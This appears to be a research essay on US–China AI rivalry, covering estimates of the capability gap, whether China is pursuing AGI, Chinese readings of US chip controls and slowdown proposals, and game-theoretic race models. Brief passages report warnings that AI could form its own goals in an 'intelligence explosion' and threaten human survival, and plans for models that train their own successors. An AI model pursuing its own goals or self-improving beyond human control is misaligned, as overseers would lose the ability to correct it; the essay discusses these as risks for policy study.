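DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s remains credible. The GPU hours, model size and amount of training data it reported are consistent with one another, and it could legally buy H800s until October 2023. Whether DeepSeek also had banned chips is less clear. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the company had obtained large numbers of H100s. Nvidia disputed this and said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

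### Hidden or unread?

Decoupling does not explain most of the surprise, because most of the relevant information was already public. DeepSeek had published its methods, prices and weights, and specialists had noticed. In November 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview with Liang. On the day V3 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, praised it on social media and marvelled at its tiny budget. Investors took another month to react.

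According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If he is right, decoupling cannot explain Washington's surprise, because the Chinese government also missed them despite DeepSeek being a Chinese company. But Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with experts and business leaders held on the day R1 came out, so at least some Chinese officials had already noticed him.

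Contact with Chinese researchers might still have helped Americans know what to read. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Few American professors therefore had a former student there whom they could ask about the company. An American with such a contact might have read the V2 paper in May instead of the following January. This is a much weaker claim than saying that decoupling hid DeepSeek, and it also applies to Americans who could easily have learned about China but didn't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes intelligent people in the AI industry who begin, "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do.

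The American government paid closer attention after DeepSeek. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it was released, and found it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. Markets and commentators were slower to adjust. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused anxiety in Silicon Valley again, and analysts Shen consulted thought the gap with the United States could narrow within "weeks".

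### How many months behind?

Estimates for 2026 differ, but all put the United States ahead. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, while Graylin put Chinese models in general two or three months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including V4, matched closed models that were four to seven months older, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute's estimate had been six to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January 2026 and the date of its analysis.

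Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. K3 looked close to the frontier on those benchmarks but far behind on the American and British governments' test of attacks on software.

Other estimates are percentages, which are easy to misread. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting about 3 percent. If one model answers 97 percent of a test's questions correctly and another answers 94 percent, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second model makes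 twice as many mistakes. Such a gap can shrink because the weaker model has improved, or because both models score too close to full marks for the test to measure the difference between them.

The gap has probably narrowed all the same, because several methods show it. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A DeepSeek model came second in the company's cybersecurity ranking, although official testers had found Chinese models weak in that field only months before. All these estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they understate the American lead if Chinese companies are holding back less.

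Liang gave one of the largest estimates of the gap. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, he told investors that China was 12 to 18 months behind, with a twentieth of the compute, and that he hoped to cut the gap to six months and then three. If he meant this literally, someone with inside knowledge thought China was further behind than CAISI did. An American who heard this would have been less alarmed than one who relied on public rankings, as people who blame decoupling for exaggerated fear would predict. But this is only one remark, and he may have been thinking of unreleased models or of how long it takes to build data centres.

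### Errors made when contact was close

Americans misjudged China just as badly when they could visit it freely. In March 2014 the *Harvard Business Review* published "Why China Can't Innovate", by three Harvard professors who had every opportunity to visit Chinese companies. By 2019 many Americans had made the opposite mistake and feared that China was about to overtake them in AI, even though joint research between the two countries in critical technologies peaked that year.

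People also misjudge AI developed in their own country. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had forecasters predict how well the best model would do a year later on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. Their median forecast was about 13 percent, but the best model scored 50 percent. The forecasters could read the American companies' papers in their own language. Well-informed people can be that wrong about their own country's AI in a single year, so the failure to foresee DeepSeek needs no special explanation.

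These examples are not a fair sample, because famous predictions tend to be extreme and nobody has collected the routine estimates that officials made in private. But there is no sign in the public record that American judgements of Chinese capabilities have become less accurate since 2019, and they have probably improved. In 2021 and 2024 prominent Americans were wrong by years, while most estimates for 2026 are within about six months of one another. The likely reason is that Chinese companies release open-weight models, which Americans can test without meeting the people who built them.

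### Is China racing to AGI?

No test measures a country's intentions, so the case that China is not racing to AGI comes mainly from official plans and budgets. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made this case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that its leaders had not made it a national target. After the success of Chinese models in 2024, the government put its effort into "AI Plus", a programme for spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a state investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They also pointed to work on a national AI law and to a Chinese body founded with government support in February 2025 as a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes.

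Chan likewise told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI to improve industry, health care, research and public services. Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that Chinese executives discuss AGI much less than Americans do, except for Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

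Low spending is weaker evidence than it seems that China is not pursuing AGI, because a country that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also spend less on data centres and talk about efficiency. Chan accepts that a shortage of chips and capital partly explains China's approach. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has. Chinese researchers expect it to grow slowly out of robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself very quickly. Americans who look only for rapid software improvement could therefore miss a Chinese effort to build AGI through robotics.

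Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence of whether China is racing to AGI. When Washington offered to sell China these more advanced chips, Chinese officials rationed them. Graylin points out that Beijing was in effect slowing its own AI developers. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have allowed all the imports and pursued self-sufficiency later, unless it thought AGI was still many years away.

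The case that China is racing comes mostly from company founders. In the same month as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article, Wu gave a speech under a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Liang went further in a meeting with investors in May 2026. A newspaper obtained a record of the meeting, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed it (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). DeepSeek has not confirmed it (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*).

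In that record, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on AGI and treats its products as by-products. He says that models have learned to reason, are now learning to act as agents, and must next learn continually from experience. After that he expects a "singularity", when a model can do almost everything people can and develops its own successor. He expects robots that can do housework and look after the elderly to come last. He calls this timetable a guess.

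The state has put some money into this ambition. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in its first round of outside funding. 林 lists a national AI industry fund among the investors, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Liang had already told potential investors what he wanted to build, so the fund's managers may well have known they were paying for AGI research. But this does not look like a Manhattan Project. Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, and the whole round came to about 1 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend that year.

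The official record is also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which is the usual Chinese term for AGI but can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. An American who read the term translated as "AGI" would have thought that Beijing had already adopted AGI as a goal.

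Thompson consulted a dozen experts in September 2026 and found that confidence in the view that China isn't pursuing AGI had weakened during the year. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told him that Chinese companies took AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that AI was now by far the technology Beijing cared most about, but that China's leaders had not concluded that everything was leading to AGI. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) likewise described a leadership concerned above all with control and with spreading AI through the economy.

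The latest evidence leaves less room to dispute that Beijing has heard of these ideas. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view. The same post reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to train itself entirely. State media had already published warnings, including an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) in February, in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first. The paper noted that his views were not necessarily its own.

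On this evidence, several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government helps them without having made AGI a goal of national policy. Americans who spoke in 2024 and 2025 of China's race to AGI were wrong to treat the companies and the state as one, or at least didn't have enough evidence to do so. Those who replied that China had no interest in AGI overlooked what DeepSeek had said openly since 2023. Some people who feared China made neither mistake. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that China would be able to compete "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". He was worried about what Beijing would do later, so its inaction that year did not prove him wrong.

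Decoupling could more plausibly have contributed to errors about intentions than to errors about capabilities, because people can download a model and test it, but that doesn't show them what a government wants. But most of the evidence in this dispute was public, and the most revealing new item, Liang's talk, took place at a private meeting that Chinese readers also learned about only through a leak.

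### From error to decision: the AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI companies, cloud providers and data-centre owners, and give the work the highest priority for supplies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report contained no evidence of this.

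A commissioner gave the belief as a reason for the recommendation, which is fairly strong evidence that it influenced the commission. But the commission might have made the same recommendation with better information. Its members could have argued, as Aschenbrenner did, that whoever built superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States should build it whatever China was doing.

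The recommendation is only weakly linked to policy. Congress had not created such a programme by December 2026. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. Even some people who wanted to beat China opposed the original idea. In March 2025 Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that if America tried to monopolise superintelligence, China could retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

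The chip controls had a larger effect. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that the Biden administration adopted them partly to secure a lead in AGI. But officials had other reasons, including the Chinese military's use of AI, and would probably have wanted a lead even if they had known that Beijing had no plan for AGI. The temporary halt to H20 sales that began in April 2025 was more closely linked to the DeepSeek shock. Members of Congress had asked for the halt within days of the market fall, arguing correctly that the chip was well suited to running reasoning models.

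## How Chinese observers judge American AI and American aims

Chinese officials rarely say in public how far ahead they think American AI is, so there are few forecasts to compare with test scores. Most of the evidence comes from military journals, university institutes, state newspapers and a few leaks.

### Chinese military writing up to 2022

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2024), hosted online by Lancaster University, covers all 140 articles in the CNKI database from 1988 to 2022 with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The articles total more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were officers, engineers, analysts and academics at Chinese military institutes, universities and companies. The study combines reading every article with using software to count the most frequent words and the words that appear next to "USA".

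The first article, from 1988, urged China to have "some sense of urgency" about American software for military decisions. Few others followed until 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, which Chinese writers understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and what an army could do with the same methods.

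Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The writers used it as a benchmark for China's progress and as a model, borrowing American ideas, policies and even terms. They usually concluded that China was behind and had to catch up, and rarely that it could soon overtake the United States. A 2017 article also put China behind Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

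These writers were right that the United States led in AI. Outsiders cannot easily check whether its armed forces also led in using it. In 2021, when Nicolas Chaillan left the US Air Force and said China had already won, three Chinese authors described the development of AI in Chinese military training as "relatively weak". People inside an army see its failed projects and slow purchases, but they know a foreign army mostly from its announcements. Those who want reform at home also have a reason to praise the rival.

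Chinese strategists seem to have overestimated how organised the Americans were. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and many of them took the reports as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy. But the Obama administration had only three months left, and President Trump did not launch a national AI initiative until 2019. China published its own national plan in July 2017, and foreign analysts noticed how much it resembled the American reports. Americans then cited the Chinese plan as evidence that China was about to take the lead. This fits Jervis's observation that people see a rival's behaviour as better planned than it is.

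The study concludes that American success made Chinese strategists anxious and that their anxiety sped up China's plans. The timing supports this, but China had begun several AI programmes before 2016. The sample is also skewed, because people who write about "intelligent" warfare usually want the army to have more of it. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for a state company that makes military electronics. Li Hao and Du Yanbo objected in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI's prospects could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few of the other writers shared their caution.

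Sam Bresnick of CSET, who reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report, also found that defence experts were worried about Chinese weaknesses such as poor data, weak networks and systems that commanders might not trust. The Lancaster sample ends before DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to the best American models, so it cannot show whether Chinese officers still admire American AI as much. Journal articles also leave out whatever the army keeps secret.

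In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Peking University scholar Qi Haotian writes that each country sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to keep up, so that both could "win the race but lose security". One fear is that AI will help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces. Chinese officers have more reason to worry about this because China has far fewer warheads than the United States.

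Qi thinks the term "security dilemma" only partly describes the problem, because both countries want to use AI to gain an advantage as well as to protect what they have. If Qi is right, better information would reassure the two armies only a little, since each would correctly believe that the other was seeking an advantage.

### Civilian AI in 2026

Chinese writers on civilian AI sound more confident, but few of them say that China leads. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha conceded, in its introduction to an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, that Chinese models still trailed the most advanced American ones (冯, 2026, *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？*). Cai said China had work to do in core technology, industrial use and international reach. Liang Wenfeng's estimate of the gap was unusually large, and if it was wrong, it probably overstated the American lead.

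State media prefer to measure popularity. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and that developers had made more than 113,000 new versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures show that many people use Chinese models. The best American models can't be downloaded, so a reader who took downloads as a measure of ability would overestimate China.

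### The chip controls as containment

Cai described to Guancha how American policy had changed across three administrations. Officials in Trump's first term focused on who could obtain a technology, and blocked particular companies and deals. Biden's officials focused on what limits AI's capabilities, so they restricted inputs ranging from chip design and manufacturing tools to high-bandwidth memory. Cai concluded that the target had shifted from individual products to the whole process by which China develops frontier AI. Trump's second administration then made AI part of a wider technology diplomacy. According to Cai, all three administrations saw China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI.

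Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a milder version of the complaint in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). Xiao writes that talk of winning the AI race now dominates many policy discussions in Washington, and asks Americans not to view every part of AI governance in terms of "technological containment".

American officials gave a narrower explanation. When the Commerce Department announced the controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The following April, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the measures were a "technology blockade".

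But three weeks before the controls, Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. That speech is compatible with the official explanation. Washington's stated worry was military, but it could not tell which chips would end up in military use, so it tried to hold back all of China's most advanced computing. Chinese readers who concluded that the controls also aimed to slow civilian frontier AI were therefore right.

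The claim that Washington wants to stop China's development as a whole goes further than the evidence. The controls left most trade alone, including trade in ordinary chips. Washington's willingness to allow H200 sales for a share of the proceeds would also be strange if its only aim were to keep China weak. Some Americans want a tougher policy. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, urges "maximum pressure" through export controls, for example, but a Chinese analyst would be wrong to quote it as government policy.

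Chinese critics may also overestimate how consistent American policy is. Cai's three-stage account fairly summarizes the main measures, but any such account makes policy look more deliberate than it was. The reversal on H20 sales in the summer of 2025 would have surprised a Chinese official who expected steadily tighter controls. It would still have been sensible to prepare for tighter controls, since no Chinese company could know how long the new permission would last.

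Reading American policy as containment also affects what Chinese officials want to discuss. When the two governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, says Beijing is asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while limiting its compute.

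### Scholars, companies, the army and the leadership

University scholars are the easiest group to study, because they publish in English and meet foreigners. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a newsletter on AI safety in China collected several of their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai warned that both countries might become less safe as each tried harder to protect itself through a technological advantage. She wanted them to exchange accident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington had written alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted to build on the two countries' agreement that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

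These scholars worry about American motives but also take American warnings about AI seriously. According to the newsletter, their statements are not official policy. They may also be more moderate than their colleagues, since people who favour dialogue are more likely to write for foreigners and be invited to meet them.

The newsletter also includes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of AI's rapid progress. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. Because of the institute's ties, the essay is somewhat better evidence than a professor's article of what officials were reading, though not of what they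 had decided.

People at Chinese AI companies probably know American models best, since many have used or distilled them, but they say little in public about American aims. Liang's leaked remarks are much more about AGI, chips and the size of the gap than about what Washington wants. Company staff have reasons to be careful, because they depend on the government for permission to travel and sometimes for money.

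The army's published articles show how some officers and engineers argued, but not what commanders believe. Outsiders know even less about what the leadership believes. Its official statements show which position it wants foreigners to hear, and claims about its private thinking often come second-hand. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported an unnamed Chinese academic's view that AGI was not driving party policy. That view may have been right, but foreign readers cannot check what it was based on.

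### Reactions to the calls for a slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. It called for leading laboratories to slow down or pause together, if each could verify that the others were doing the same. Less than two weeks later, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University, attributed the proposal mostly to the company's interests.

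Three days before the report, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion. A reputation for safety would help it attract buyers. Five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers also pointed out that Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos. They doubted that anyone could verify a pause, since companies could continue training in private data centres.

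Most of these arguments came from Americans. The Fudan researchers cited the *Financial Times*, Axios and CNBC, and quoted David Sacks, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Lack of access to American debates therefore cannot explain the researchers' suspicion, which many Americans shared.

The Fudan researchers' analysis has the same weakness as American claims that companies invented the China threat for profit, because Anthropic could benefit from the warning and also believe it. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop its limits on the Defense Department's use of its technology for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which the company said could cost it billions of dollars. Many people would take such a sacrifice as some evidence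 of sincerity, but the researchers described the dispute as part of the company's branding. If they treat both profit and loss as marketing, it is hard to see what Anthropic could do to persuade them.

The dispute also makes it harder to see Anthropic and Washington as partners in a single plan. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models for foreigners, including those on its own staff. The Fudan researchers described this order and joked that Trump and his commerce secretary might have read Anthropic's proposal closely.

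Amodei made a second appeal in an essay on 12 September, this time saying openly that he wanted to keep an American lead. He argued that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises the reactions of three Chinese researchers in Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiao said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

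Global Times' editors called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A longer Global Times report that week quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a Beijing research institute, as saying that leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for others. Global Times also mentioned Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from new shareholders, its huge orders for computing power, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Altman backed the slowdown. It concluded that the companies' real aim was to stay dominant.

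Global Times could find Amodei's aim, at least, in his own essay, which asked for a slowdown and for measures to keep China behind. Even if he sincerely feared the technology, his plan could still be unfair to China. A Chinese official could accept every warning in the essay and still reject the plan, because China would have to slow down while the United States continued to deny it chips.

The government's reaction was more restrained. Asked about the essay on 14 September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of a slowdown. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". If so, the ministry treated one executive's opinion as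 national policy. But an Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes similar remarks as a reply to the American accusations of distillation, so the ministry may not have been talking about the essay.

Some Chinese experts discussed the danger of an AI race as well as America's motives. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), they warned that the winner would still face the same AI risks as everyone else. Global Times published this article two days before Qi Xijia's, in which experts saw support for and opposition to a moratorium as the same attempt to contain China. So even a state newspaper printed more than one argument, though all of them blamed Washington.

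By December some experts were rejecting a slowdown on its merits. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). His objection doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's and Altman's sincerity. An Indian newspaper reported the forum under the headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), but these were experts and advisers, whose views China's leaders may not share.

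The evidence about these reactions is thin and comes mostly from one state newspaper, a Fudan research office and short reports of a single forum. It shows that suspicion was common among people who commented publicly, but not how common it was among engineers or senior officials.

### Missing information, distrust or censorship?

Chinese readers have access to most American writing about advanced AI. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI studied how mainland media covered four American essays, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, AI Frontiers, 2026). All four seemed to be freely accessible in China. The coverage of Amodei's essay probably had more than a million readers, and one popular account called him "gentle and elegant". Of the 61 Chinese articles and posts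 studied, 85 percent took no position on the essay they described.

But much of the coverage left out what the essays said about China. Competition between the two countries was central to all four essays, but only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent did for Amodei's essay. The financial site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting company's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The researcher thinks editors probably made these changes themselves, to stay out of trouble or because their readers were more interested in technology.

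Censorship of this kind makes American writers seem friendlier than they are, so it cannot explain exaggerated fear of the United States. To someone who read only the shortened translation in January, Amodei would have seemed a thoughtful man worried about dangerous AI. In September, the same reader would have read in Global Times that he wanted to contain China. Both descriptions are partly true, but the reader might think that Amodei had changed his mind or had been hiding his real aims.

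Limits on debate probably affect the discussion of American aims more. A Chinese scholar can safely write that Washington exaggerates the threat from China, but it is much riskier to write that Washington has good reason to fear what the Chinese army will do with AI, or that Beijing's own secrecy makes the fear worse. Public agreement that the controls are containment therefore shows little about how many experts privately accept part of the American explanation. Xiao's criticism of the race story comes fairly close to blaming both sides.

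Missing information affects Chinese judgments of the newest American models most. It affects judgments of American policy much less, because the laws, speeches and arguments are public. Chinese observers who overestimate how united Americans are have usually seen evidence of disagreement, so distrust explains their mistake better than a shortage of sources does. For example, the Fudan researchers described the government's fight with Anthropic in detail, and Global Times quoted Sacks attacking Amodei's plan.

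Lost contact could still make it harder for Chinese observers to judge whether Americans' worries about AI are sincere. They can read about an American company's share sales and chip orders in the newspapers, but these do not show whether its engineers fear what they are building. Xiao has taken part in unofficial meetings between the two countries' experts, and writes in her May article that many on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is going. Observers who have never met those Americans can judge them only by the essays and share prices.

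## Whether knowing more about a rival slows a race

Better information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what it reveals. A country that learns it is far ahead can be more careful without falling behind, but one that learns its rival is level with it has a reason to hurry. Economists and political scientists have worked through both effects in formal models, which are games with simple, exact rules. These models can show what would have to be true for better information to slow Washington and Beijing down, but they can't predict what either will do.

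*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its enmity, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

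Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know no team's capability, including their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For each case they looked for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both know both.

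A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. The winner is then likely to have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

This result depends on the model's parameters. If the importance of capability (μ) is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when enmity and the importance of capability are low, and otherwise guard their secrets. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

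In this model, teams that know nothing are always the safest, but that case hardly describes American and Chinese companies, which can compare their AI models on dozens of tests. The useful comparison is between rivals who know only their own strength and rivals who also know each other's.

### When a small lead decides the race

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Two states each have a capability x and choose a level of safety s, and their performance is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is

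P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) ÷ (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is zero, the race is a coin toss. When m is very large, the slightest lead is enough. With η for enmity, state i expects

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

Suppose two evenly matched rivals both choose a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. One of them considers cutting its safety level to 0.7, which would raise its performance by 0.2. Its chance of winning would rise to only 60 percent if m is 2, but to 98 percent if m is 20.

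| Position of the state considering the cut | m | Expects at s = 0.9 | Expects at s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 2 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| Level with its rival | 20 | 0.675 | 0.696 |
| 0.6 behind in performance | 20 | 0.45000 | 0.45008 |
| 0.6 ahead in performance | 20 | 0.900 | 0.700 |

The cut in safety benefits a state that is level with its rival only in the decisive race. The other state's expected payoff is then just 0.36 if it stays at 0.9, so it does better to match the cut. Both now expect 0.525, which is less than they started with, and the risk of disaster has risen from 10 to 30 percent. Both also have a reason to cut again. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero shows that two states that know they are level will settle at a safety of 2 ÷ (mη), or at full safety if that number is above one. With an enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety when m is 2 but a safety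 of only 0.2 when m is 20, which raises the risk of disaster to 80 percent.

A state that trails by 0.6 would gain less than 0.0001 from the same cut. It could catch up by cutting its safety to 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be only 0.375, less than it would get by letting a careful rival win.

Public information therefore makes states more careful when it reveals a wide gap and less careful when it reveals a narrow one. If decisiveness (m) is low, even level rivals have little reason to cut corners, so the benefit outweighs the harm, but the harm can be greater if decisiveness is high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer when m was below about 6 and riskier above it. That threshold cannot be applied directly to AI because the value of m depends on the scale used to measure capability, and there is no agreed scale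 for a country's AI.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This assumption seems to fit AI better, since a company in second place also trains and releases powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a state takes fewer precautions when its rival cares less about disasters. An American belief that Chinese developers are careless could therefore make American developers less careful, even if everyone agreed about whose models were better.

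### Uncertain states and mistaken ones

In these models, a state may be uncertain about a rival's capabilities, but it has correct beliefs about the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. The argument about decoupling is mostly about misperception, so the models test it only indirectly.

The table shows that in a decisive race, a state that is 0.6 ahead should keep its safety at 0.9. If it wrongly believes its rival is level, it will think it can gain by cutting safety to 0.7. Better information would then remove the reason for the cut, as people who blame separation for exaggerated fear would expect. But if a state believes it is far ahead when it is level, better information will give it a reason to cut safety.

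The effect of better information depends on which mistakes it corrects. By 2026 most American estimates put Chinese models several months behind, and there was no large overestimate left to correct. More accurate test scores would probably do little to reassure Washington, and might alarm it if they showed a smaller gap than expected. Information about unreleased models and Beijing's intentions could do more to reassure it.

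### When a pause makes sense

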